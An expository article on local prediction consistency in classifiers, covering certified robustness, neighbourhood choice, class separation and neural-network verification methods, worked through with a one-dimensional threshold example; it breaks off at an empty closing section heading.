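# Local prediction consistency in classifiers: certifying robustness and bounding expected loss

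## What a locally consistent prediction is

A classifier's prediction at an input is locally consistent when the classifier assigns the same class to every input that counts as close to it. For example, a spam filter's prediction for an email is locally consistent under one-word deletions if the output stays "spam" whichever single word someone deletes. Engineers care about local consistency because sensor noise, compression and attackers all alter inputs slightly. Statisticians care because, if a classifier behaves much the same on similar inputs, its performance on a sample may indicate how it will perform on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

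### Classifiers, loss and the generalisation gap

A classifier is a function f that maps each input x to one class from a finite set. The usual way to score it is the 0-1 loss, which Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, illustrate with a spam filter: for an input x with true class y, the loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 if f(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The expected loss, or risk, is the average over the distribution D from which inputs and their true classes come:

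R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

With 0-1 loss, the expected loss R(f) is the error rate on new inputs. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) point out in *Stability and Generalization* that R(f) can't be computed because D is unknown. The obvious substitute is the training loss, which is the average loss on the n examples used to train the classifier. The training loss tends to be lower than the expected loss because the learning algorithm picked f to do well on those examples. The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss.

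The threshold example is a one-dimensional case in which these quantities are easy to compute. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The classifier outputs 1 from 0.50 upward and 0 below. The true label is 1 from 0.52 upward, except between 0.90 and 0.93, and 0 everywhere else. The classifier is therefore wrong between 0.50 and 0.52 and between 0.90 and 0.93, so its expected loss is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. If a training set of 100 inputs contained only two from those intervals, the training loss would be 0.02 and the generalisation gap 0.03.

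### Stable and unstable inputs

Local consistency is defined relative to a neighbourhood, the set of inputs chosen to count as close to x. The most common choice is all inputs within a fixed distance r of x, called the radius. An input x is stable, or locally consistent, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in its neighbourhood, whether or not f(x) matches the true label y. It is unstable if at least one neighbour receives a different class.

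One can put the same thing as a distance. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius of f at x as the shortest distance from x to an input with a different predicted class:

ρ(f, x) = inf{ d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

This is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the place where the predicted class changes. An input with ρ(f, x) > r is stable at radius r, and one with ρ(f, x) < r is unstable. (If the two are exactly equal, the answer turns on which class the boundary point itself receives. In the threshold example only two inputs lie at exactly distance r from the boundary, one on each side, and together they have probability zero.)

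In the threshold example the distance is |x − 0.50|. At radius 0.05 the unstable inputs run from 0.45 to 0.55, so the unstable fraction, meaning the probability that an input is unstable, is 0.10. Doubling the radius doubles the fraction to 0.20, so an unstable fraction is meaningful only when its radius is given. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid choosing a radius by averaging the distance over the data distribution, and they call this average class stability. In this example it is 0.25. The average doesn't show how many inputs are very close to the boundary.

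Wang and colleagues note that only a constant classifier is stable at every input, because on any path from an input of predicted class 0 to one of predicted class 1, the output has to switch somewhere. They therefore measure stability on inputs drawn from the data distribution, where the boundary may run through regions in which inputs rarely occur.

A classifier's confidence doesn't show how stable its prediction is. Most classifiers compute a numerical score and then convert it to a class. Suppose the one in the threshold example computes 1000(x − 0.50) and outputs 1 when the score is at least zero. At x = 0.51 the score is 10, which the standard logistic conversion turns into a confidence of 0.99995, yet lowering x by just over 0.01 flips the class. Without the factor of 1000, the confidence at 0.51 falls to about 0.5025, but every prediction stays the same. von Berg and colleagues make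 the general point that rescaling a score doesn't move the decision boundary. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) makes a similar point about training data, warning that an example can have a very large margin and a tiny loss and still lie in an unstable region. "Margin" there means a gap between scores, but in other papers, including the one by von Berg and colleagues, it means the distance to the boundary.

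### Stable does not mean right

Stability compares the classifier with itself, and correctness compares it with the truth. Every input therefore falls into one of four cells. For the threshold example at radius 0.05 the masses are:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 0.87 (below 0.45, from 0.55 to 0.90, above 0.93) | 0.03 (from 0.90 to 0.93) | 0.90 |
| Unstable | 0.08 (from 0.45 to 0.50 and from 0.52 to 0.55) | 0.02 (from 0.50 to 0.52) | 0.10 |
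| Total | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues call a classifier astute at an input where it is both stable and right, so astuteness here is 0.87. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) define the boundary error as the share of inputs where the classifier is right but unstable, which is 0.08 here.

The cell to worry about contains the predictions that are stable and wrong. More than half of the errors in the threshold example are there, and a valid proof of stability exists for nearly every one of them. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues report in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* that, in practice, models trained for robustness are often both robust and inaccurate on many samples, which creates a false sense of safety.

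A more accurate classifier can also be less stable. Replacing the classifier in the threshold example with a perfect one, which matches the true label everywhere, lowers the error from 0.05 to 0. But the perfect classifier has boundaries at 0.52, 0.90 and 0.93, so the unstable fraction rises from 0.10 to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which inputs are uniform on the unit interval and the true label alternates between stripes whose width equals the radius. Every input is then unstable for the perfect classifier, whereas a classifier that always outputs the same class has no unstable inputs but an error of 1/2.

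Published figures usually fill in only part of the table. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) lists a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The model's ordinary accuracy was 89.7%. Its robust accuracy, the share of images whose predictions were both right and stable when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, was 59.5%. If we take those numbers at face value, 30.2% of the images were right but unstable. The remaining 10.3% were wrong, and we can't tell from the two figures how many of those were stable. The unstable fraction could therefore be anywhere from 30.2% to 40.5%.

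Part of the trouble is that "robust" has several definitions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what the prediction at a neighbour x′ has to differ from before the neighbour counts as a failure:

- the prediction at the original input x, which is instability as defined above and needs no true label;
- the true label of x, which gives the robust risk, and which Zhang and Sun also use when they call a classifier robust at an example;
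- the true label of x′ itself, so that the neighbour is an actual mistake.

For the threshold example, these give 0.10, 0.13 and 0.25. The last is much larger because it covers every input within 0.05 of either stretch of errors, including all those from 0.85 to 0.98, where the classifier's output never changes.

The definitions coincide if the classifier is right on the original inputs and the true label is constant within each neighbourhood, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. Without it, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output 1 only when every variable on a list equals 1, applied to random bit strings. If the learned rule lists 100 variables and the true rule lists 5, the learned rule looks extremely robust when judged only by changes in its output, which take about 50 bit flips on average, but reaching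 an input that it gets wrong takes at most 6.

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the comparison with the true label of x′ should be the default. I think that's hard to dispute if the aim is to find out how often a system can be made to give a wrong answer.

A definition based on true labels is hard to apply, because nobody has a true label for every possible neighbour of a photograph. Anyone with access to the classifier can check whether its output changes, so most certificates concern prediction change. They therefore miss cases where the true label changes but the prediction does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, enough to change what they depicted while the model's output stayed fixed. This reduced the true accuracy of some defended models, including certified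 ones, to the level of random guessing.

### Changes to the input and changes to the training set

Learning theory has an older notion of stability that concerns a different object. Local consistency takes one finished classifier and varies the input. Algorithmic stability takes a learning algorithm and varies the training set. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's strongest version, an algorithm A has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every example i in it and every test example z,

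|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_{S∖i}, z)| ≤ β,

where A_S is the classifier trained on S and A_{S∖i} the one trained without example i. Replacing an example instead of removing it changes the loss by at most 2β.

Bousquet and Elisseeff show that the average generalisation gap equals the average difference between the loss on a fresh example after training without it and the loss on that example after training with it in place of one of the original examples. If swapping one example barely changes this loss, the average gap is small.

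Neither kind of stability implies the other. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the classifier of the threshold example has perfect uniform stability (β = 0), but a tenth of the inputs are still unstable. Conversely, an algorithm could count the training examples labelled 1 and return "always 0" if the count is even and "always 1" if it is odd. Either classifier is constant, so every input is stable at every radius, but removing one example labelled 1 from the training data flips every prediction.

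Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, make the same distinction between stability, which concerns nearly identical training sets, and what they call robustness, which concerns a test example close to a training example. Terminology still varies. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses "local consistency" for a property of an ensemble of models around an input, which combines the models' average margin with a penalty for variability.

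### A guarantee for one input and a bound on average loss

Local consistency has two uses. The first is to certify that a single input is stable, either by proof or with a stated confidence. With a certificate for x = 0.80 at radius 0.05, an engineer knows that noise of up to 0.05 cannot change the output there. The certificate requires neither a true label nor any knowledge of D. The second use is to bound expected loss, for example by showing that the error rate on new inputs is at most 8%, with 95% confidence over the draw of the sample.

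Certificates alone cannot give such a bound, as the threshold example shows. If we swap every true label for its opposite, the classifier does not change, so every certificate remains valid, but the expected loss rises from 0.05 to 0.95. Certifying more inputs would not help, because the same is true even when every stable input has a certificate.

Labels at the certified inputs show whether the classifier is correct at those inputs, but not whether it is correct throughout their neighbourhoods. For example, the classifier is stable and correct at 0.89. It outputs 1 throughout the neighbourhood from 0.84 to 0.94, but the true label is 0 on 30% of that neighbourhood. Inferring that the classifier is also correct at neighbouring inputs requires an assumption about the true labels, such as truth proximity.

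How much probability the certified neighbourhoods cover also matters. Ten intervals of width 0.1 cover the unit interval, but covering a unit cube in d dimensions takes 10^d cubes of that width, or 10^784 for an image of 784 pixels. Real data occupy a small part of that space, but finding out which part, and how probability is distributed within it, again takes data or an assumption.

von Berg and colleagues go the way of assumptions. Their bound on the generalisation gap relies on isoperimetry, a condition on the data distribution under which any slowly varying function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, and they argue that some restriction of this sort is unavoidable for their kind of result. Xu and Mannor instead divide the data space into cells, fixed before the sample arrives, and pay for uncertainty about how much probability each cell holds. The payment can be ruinous.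 *COMPLEX* (2026), a method for classifying data by topological features, certifies individual predictions and then follows Xu and Mannor's route to a bound on expected loss. The paper itself describes the result as proved but "numerically vacuous".

Algorithmic stability has the same problem. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use formal verification to bound how much the loss can change when one example in the observed training set is replaced. They stress that this bound does not by itself limit the expected generalisation gap, which averages over all the training sets that could be drawn. To bound that gap, they also limit how quickly the first bound can grow as more examples change, and use a probabilistic argument to relate the observed training set to the others.

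## Choosing the neighbourhood

Certifying that a classifier is stable around an input x requires first deciding which inputs count as close to x. The usual choices are a ball around x, a list of edits to x, a family of realistic distortions, and a fixed cell of the input space. A classifier can look stable under one choice and unstable under another. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports that one network was highly sensitive to pixel noise but slightly less vulnerable to changes in contrast and brightness.

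### Balls, lists, distortions and cells

A norm ball of radius r around an input x contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel value move by up to r, independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.031 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ2, so a radius is meaningful only when the norm is given.

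The ℓ∞ ball is popular largely because it sets a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, which is the format that most verification programs (programs that try to prove properties of neural networks) accept. Radii vary widely. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark with a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-10 images and another that perturbs anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values of a larger photograph. In a third, for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components, between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.

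A finite list of edits suits text and other discrete data. An email of 200 words has 200 one-word deletions, and running the classifier on each of them shows whether any changes the prediction. The list soon becomes too long to check, since there are 19,900 ways to delete two words and about 2.5 billion ways to delete five. A list also leaves gaps when the change is continuous, because checking rotations of 1° and 2° doesn't prove that the prediction stays the same at 1.5°.

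Many real disturbances change all the coordinates together. When a camera turns, every pixel value changes, but the possible images form only a curve in image space. A ball large enough to contain that curve also contains a huge number of images that no camera movement could produce, and the classifier may fail on some of those.

In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues compared two ways of defining the neighbourhood for distortions such as motion blur or an audio filter. The first describes the distortion by a single strength z. A small network in front of the classifier turns z into the distorted input, so a verification program only has to consider an interval of values for z. The second draws a box around all the distorted versions of each input. On 3,564 problems with filters and blur, the first method proved stability in 2,582 cases and the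 second in none. With the box, nearly all the problems ended in a counterexample that the real distortion could not have produced, though Duong and colleagues acknowledge that the box may not have been the tightest possible. Time-warping, which stretches and compresses a signal, was harder even for the first method, which proved stability in 947 of 1,944 problems and ran out of time on the rest.

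Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do something similar for camera movement, assuming that the scene is roughly flat, like a road sign or a runway. They measure neighbourhoods in degrees and metres, which an engineer can compare with the tolerance of a camera mount. For a classifier of runway visibility, they could certify only 16% of test images against shifts of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of 1°. On MNIST digits, the certified share was 76% for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°. The method's bounds on the pixel values become looser as the angle grows, so some digits may be stable at 10° even though none could be certified.

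Even a neighbourhood based on physical changes involves arbitrary choices. Turning a camera brings into view a strip of the scene that the original photograph doesn't include, so anyone simulating the turn has to choose how to fill that strip. Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images for turns of up to 2.5° when they filled the strip with black, and 42% when they filled it with a mirror image of the nearby pixels.

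A partition divides the input space into disjoint cells that are fixed in advance rather than centred on each input, and two inputs are neighbours if they share a cell. Because the cells don't overlap, we can estimate each cell's probability by counting the sample points in it. Bounds on expected loss use partitions for this reason, as do some estimates of failure rates. The drawback is that the result depends on where the cell edges are. If we cut the threshold example into ten cells of width 0.1 starting at 0, the decision boundary at 0.50 coincides with an edge, so the prediction is constant in every cell and the unstable fraction is zero. If we shift the edges by 0.05, the cell from 0.45 to 0.55 contains both predictions, and the unstable fraction is 0.10.

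### Radii that are too small or too large

If the radius is smaller than the disturbances that inputs will meet in use, the certificates cover only changes too small to matter. A sign that the radius is too small is that almost every input is stable, even for a classifier known to be fragile. In the threshold example, the unstable fraction is 0.002 at radius 0.001, but this doesn't measure how stable predictions are when a sensor can be off by 0.05.

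If the radius is too large, choosing by astuteness can favour a less accurate classifier. In the threshold example, at radius 0.05, the perfect classifier has an astuteness of 0.77, while the original, which makes mistakes, has 0.87. Choosing the original may be right if disturbances of 0.05 really happen, but not if someone picked that radius because other papers use it.

The radius should come from the application where possible. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, likewise recommend testing with the application's own corruptions if they are known. One can then use the data to check whether stability at that radius is compatible with accuracy.

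### Why a classifier cannot be stable everywhere

Wang and colleagues point out that only a constant classifier is stable at every input. This holds on any connected domain, such as the unit interval or the set of all possible pixel values. Suppose a classifier is stable everywhere at a fixed radius r > 0, and a path of length L joins two inputs a and b. Points spaced at most r apart lead along the path from a to b in about L/r steps. Stability at each point means the next one receives the same class, so a and b receive the same class. On the unit interval with r = 0.05, twenty steps lead from 0 to 1.

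If the input space is connected and every input has some positive radius within which the prediction stays the same, the classifier must predict the same class everywhere, even if the radius varies from point to point. This is because the set of inputs assigned to each class is open, and a connected space can't be divided into two or more non-empty, disjoint open sets.

Neighbourhoods defined by a list of allowed edits have the same problem. Deleting words one at a time turns any email into an empty one, so if the classifier's prediction never changed under a one-word deletion, it would give every email the same class as the empty one. Partitions don't have this problem because their cells don't overlap, so no chain of neighbours leads out of a cell. A classifier can be constant within each cell and still use every class.

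Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring stability only on inputs drawn from the data distribution. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use probabilistic programs to describe which inputs are meaningful, and require stability only on those. Each restriction helps most when a gap separates the classes. The threshold example has no gap, since its inputs are spread evenly over the interval.

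### Separation between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, make the size of the gap precise. Let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of inputs of class i that can occur. The data are r-separated if

dist(X⁽ⁱ⁾, X⁽ʲ⁾) ≥ 2r for every two different classes i and j,

where dist is the smallest distance between a point of one set and a point of the other.

If the data are r-separated, a classifier that assigns each point to the class whose set is nearest is correct on all the data and stable out to radius r. If an input x has class y and a neighbour x′ is less than r away, then x′ is less than r from class y. Every other class is at least 2r from x and therefore more than r from x′, so the classifier assigns x′ to class y.

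The factor of 2 is needed. If two inputs with different labels are less than 2r apart, the point halfway between them belongs to both neighbourhoods, and whichever class that point is given, the classifier is unstable or wrong at one of the two inputs. Half the separation is therefore the largest radius at which a classifier can be stable at every data point without losing accuracy.

Yang and colleagues estimated the separation by finding the nearest training image with a different label for each training image and each test image. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains selected classes from a large photograph collection.

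| Dataset | Radius in common use | Smallest distance, training to training | Half of that | Smallest distance, test to training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The common radii are all well below half the separation. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data, and that robust models lose accuracy because of their training methods.

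The table makes the data look somewhat better separated than they are. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 examples, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels that would have made the separation zero. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and very noisy images. Tabular data can be much less separated. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five of thirteen datasets contained examples with very similar features and different labels. Dropping up to 17% of the points brought the number of separated datasets to eleven, but the paper counts a dataset as separated if the radius is at least 0.00001.

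A more basic problem is that the separation measured in a finite sample tends to be too large. It is the smallest distance between any two sampled inputs with different labels, so adding data can lower it but never raise it. In the threshold example the classes touch, so the true separation is zero, but the closest pair with different labels will be about 0.01 apart on average in a sample of 100 inputs and about 0.0001 apart in a sample of 10,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured separation in samples, while their theorem concerns every input that can occur. They argue that close pairs with different labels must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

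The edge of a class is harder to find in high dimensions. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes separated by a gap, where only one linear classifier is as robust as the gap allows. Learning that classifier requires examples near the facing edges of both classes, and the number required grows with the dimension. Such examples aren't needed to learn a classifier that is accurate but not necessarily robust.

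The separation between classes also doesn't determine how well a trained classifier will do. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that distances within a class are often much larger than the gap between classes, so the training example nearest to a new input may belong to the wrong class. Real classifiers also show no abrupt change in accuracy at half the separation. Siedel and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and tested a network trained without noise. Its accuracy was 91.7% on clean images, 84.1% with noise of up to 0.05, 59.3% at 0.106 (half the separation) and 37.5% at 0.15.

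### What overlapping classes cost

When classes touch or overlap, any positive radius lowers the best possible astuteness. In the threshold example with radius 0.05, a classifier can be astute at two inputs with different labels only if they are at least 0.10 apart. Any classifier that is astute on some inputs of each class therefore fails to be astute on a stretch of at least 0.10. Labelling the short stretch from 0.90 to 0.93 correctly as well would open further gaps, losing more astuteness than the 0.03 it gains. The best possible astuteness is therefore 1 − 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.87, even though a classifier with perfect accuracy exists.

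Zhang and Sun try to compute such a cap for real datasets. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve:

β = E[1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x)].

It is zero if every input has only one possible label. Their method then has three steps:

1. Spread each input, with its label, evenly over its neighbourhood. Mathematically this is a convolution of the data distribution with the neighbourhood, and it can only raise the Bayes error or leave it unchanged.
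2. Find the most accurate classifier for the spread-out data.
3. Add up the spread-out inputs that have a neighbour in another predicted class, and those that have no such neighbour but carry a label different from the prediction. The cap is 1 minus this total.

For the threshold example, step 3 gives 0.10 around the boundary at 0.52 and 0.03 for the short stretch. The cap is therefore 0.87, which matches the exact answer.

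On Moons, a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, spreading the inputs with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The cap on certified accuracy was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the cap was 67.49%, and the best published certified accuracy in 2023 was 62.84%. On every dataset tested, the cap fell as the radius grew.

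The formula isn't a valid upper bound in general, so these numbers don't show that the field has nearly reached a limit. Suppose that half of all inputs sit at 0 and have class 0, and the other half sit at 1 and have class 1. A threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly and is stable for all of them at radius 0.4. Step 1 spreads the two points over the intervals from −0.4 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4. A quarter of the spread-out inputs now have a neighbour in the other class, so the formula gives an upper bound of 75%, although the true value is 100%. This happens because the formula moves each input in step 1 and then checks stability around the moved copy in step 3.

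Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 figure is that Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of images with kernel density estimation, which smooths the sample and can make separate classes overlap. Yang and colleagues' construction gives a classifier that is right and stable at 2/255 on every image in the dataset. This classifier would need the test labels in advance, so it is useless in practice, but its existence shows that 67.49% can't be an upper limit on the score for those images.

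Zhang and Sun answer the separation argument by pointing to information lost when a photograph is taken or compressed, and to a relabelling project in which over a third of the CIFAR-10 images it covered had no single agreed label. This is good evidence that the Bayes error isn't zero, and certified accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the Bayes error. But Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error of their two image datasets at only 3.1% to 5.2%, so unclear labels account for little of the 32.5 points missing from the CIFAR-10 cap.

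### Letting the neighbourhood vary

A single radius for all inputs must be small enough for the most crowded part of the data. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe two clusters of different classes close together and a third cluster far from both. A radius large enough to be useful in the third cluster makes the neighbourhoods of the first two overlap. They propose giving each input its own radius, as large as the surrounding data allow.

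Their starting point is the Bayes classifier, which always outputs the more likely label and so attains the Bayes error. Let μ⁺ be the inputs where it outputs +1 and μ⁻ those where it outputs −1. The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier assigns any point, including points where no data occur, to whichever of the two sets is nearer. The neighbourhood of an input x in μ⁺ is

Vₓ = {x′ : d(x, x′) < d(x′, μ⁻)},

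the points closer to x than to anything in the opposite class. (Inputs whose two labels are equally likely count as part of the opposite class here, and their own neighbourhood contains nothing but themselves.)

In the threshold example, the neighbourhood of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.85, with each end halfway to the nearest input of the other class on that side. The neighbourhood of 0.915, in the middle of the short stretch, runs only from 0.9075 to 0.9225. With these neighbourhoods the perfect classifier is stable at every input, whereas its unstable fraction was 0.23 at a fixed radius of 0.05.

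Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this holds in general. The classifier's astuteness, measured with the neighbourhoods Vₓ, equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, so stability does not reduce accuracy. They also prove that no classifier can match that accuracy with neighbourhoods that are strictly larger at every input.

Vₓ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown, so one can't determine the neighbourhood of a given input and certify it. The paper instead shows that a classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest training examples approaches the ideal as the sample size n grows, if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. With k of order log n or less, the classifier can fail to approach the ideal even when its accuracy converges to the best possible, because stability requires the vote to be correct throughout a region, which takes more votes than being correct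 at a single point.

Variable neighbourhoods also change what a stability figure means. The perfect classifier in the threshold example is stable at 0.5199, but only against an increase of less than 0.00005. Sensor noise doesn't shrink near a class boundary, so someone with a known noise level still needs to know what share of inputs have neighbourhoods at least as large as the noise, and measuring that requires a fixed radius again.

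## Proving that the prediction cannot change nearby

To prove that a classifier is stable at an input x, one has to rule out every neighbour with a different predicted class without checking the neighbours one at a time. Most neural networks compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. If i is the predicted class at x, the margin over a rival class j at a neighbour x′ is

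m_j(x′) = s_i(x′) − s_j(x′),

where s_i and s_j are the two scores. The input is stable if every margin is positive throughout the neighbourhood. Exact search finds the smallest margin. Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates are cheaper and find a number that the smallest margin can't be below. All of these give deterministic proofs, unlike randomised smoothing, whose guarantees rest on random samples and hold with a stated confidence.

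### Exact search

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function is the ReLU, which outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. On the unit interval, the threshold example is equivalent to a network with two neurons:

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(x + 0.5), m = 2a₁ − a₂.

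Here m equals x − 0.5, and the classifier outputs 1 when m is at least zero.

A ReLU is either active, passing on its input, or inactive, giving 0. If we fix the state of every neuron, the whole network is linear and the smallest margin is easy to compute. An exact method has to cover all the combinations of states. One way is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a standard encoding adds a 0-or-1 variable b and four constraints on the output a:

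a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

For each ReLU with input z and output a, setting the binary variable b to 1 forces a = z, and setting it to 0 forces a = 0. For each rival class, a solver then minimises the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, over all inputs in the neighbourhood. If every minimum is positive, the prediction is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Otherwise, the solver returns a nearby input where a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class.

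*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares encodings of this kind on a network for MNIST digits with 96 hidden neurons. These neurons have 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, combinations of states. Exact verification is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Solvers reduce the work by ruling out many combinations at once. When Li and colleagues find that a combination is impossible, they look for a few neurons that are enough to cause the conflict and exclude every other combination in which those neurons have the same states. This made their search up to 13 times as fast. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses a similar technique from logic solvers.

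### Carrying bounds through the layers

Bound propagation computes a range for every neuron, starting from the range of the inputs. The lower bound on a weighted sum combines the lower bounds of the terms with positive weights and the upper bounds of those with negative weights. For the threshold example at x = 0.62 with radius 0.05, the input and a₁ both lie between 0.57 and 0.67, and a₂ lies between 1.07 and 1.17. The lower bound on the margin is 2 × 0.57 − 1.17 = −0.03, while the true minimum is 0.07. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest a₁ with the largest a₂, although no single input produces both.

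Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly track such dependencies by enclosing each neuron's output between two linear functions. Both neurons in the example are active over the whole range, so the margin simplifies to 2x − (x + 0.5) = x − 0.5, and the bound is exactly 0.07. These methods lose precision when a neuron can be either active or inactive. If its input z ranges from −1 to 3, the lowest straight line above the ReLU is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 this line gives 0.75, although the neuron outputs 0. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

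Branch and bound tightens a loose result by dividing the problem. If we split the range from 0.57 to 0.67 in half, the simple interval method gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.57 − 1.12 = 0.02 on the left half and 2 × 0.62 − 1.17 = 0.07 on the right. Both are positive, so the input is stable. Splitting the input range works when there are few inputs. For images, verifiers usually pick a neuron that could be in either state and treat the two states as separate cases, each with tighter bounds. They keep splitting until they prove every case, find a counterexample or run out of time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 verification competition combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

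### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the vector s of class scores has constant L in the Euclidean norm:

‖s(x′) − s(x)‖₂ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖₂.

The margin over class j is the inner product of s with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

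|m_j(x′) − m_j(x)| ≤ √2·L·‖x′ − x‖₂.

Therefore, if the top score leads the runner-up by m at x, every margin stays positive when ‖x′ − x‖₂ < m/(√2·L). With m = 1.2 and L = 2, the certified radius is 1.2/2.83, or about 0.42. If we knew only that each score has Lipschitz constant 2, the gap between two scores could shrink at a rate of up to 4, and the certified radius would be 1.2/4 = 0.30.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead bounds the margin directly. It certifies an input at radius r if each margin m_j exceeds K_j·r, where K_j is a Lipschitz constant for that margin. In the threshold example, K is 1 and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. Rescaling the score multiplies m and K by the same factor, so the radius stays the same.

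The hard part is finding a good constant. Xu and Sivaranjani (2026) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing the exact one is NP-hard. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound that is easy to compute. A weight matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. For the two-neuron network, the norms are √2 and √5, so the product is 3.16, although the margin never changes faster than 1. Using 3.16 instead of 1 reduces the certified radius at x = 0.62 from 0.12 to 0.038. The norms also have to be accurate. Murray found that simple formulas overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, which inflates the product over all the layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

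Another approach is to design the network so that the product is tight. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so each orthogonal layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the matrices orthogonal throughout training and mixes information between neighbouring image positions by shifting values, which also preserves length. It has versions with 1 to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and proved stable) by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1. The design leaves out attention, the central operation of transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

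A global constant has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while a local constant covers only a region around x. Suppose the score in the threshold example rose with slope 1 up to 0.90 and slope 10 beyond it. No prediction would change, but the global constant would be 10 and the certified radius at 0.62 would fall from 0.12 to 0.012. A local constant for inputs from 0.50 to 0.74 would still be 1, so it would still certify a radius of 0.12. However, a constant computed for inputs within 0.05 of x can't certify a radius larger than 0.05.

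Xu and Sivaranjani obtain local constants by working out how steep each neuron's response can be within the region. In small enough regions, their upper bounds come close to the value given by the network's exact derivative. But local constants have to be recomputed for every input, whereas a global constant is computed once.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

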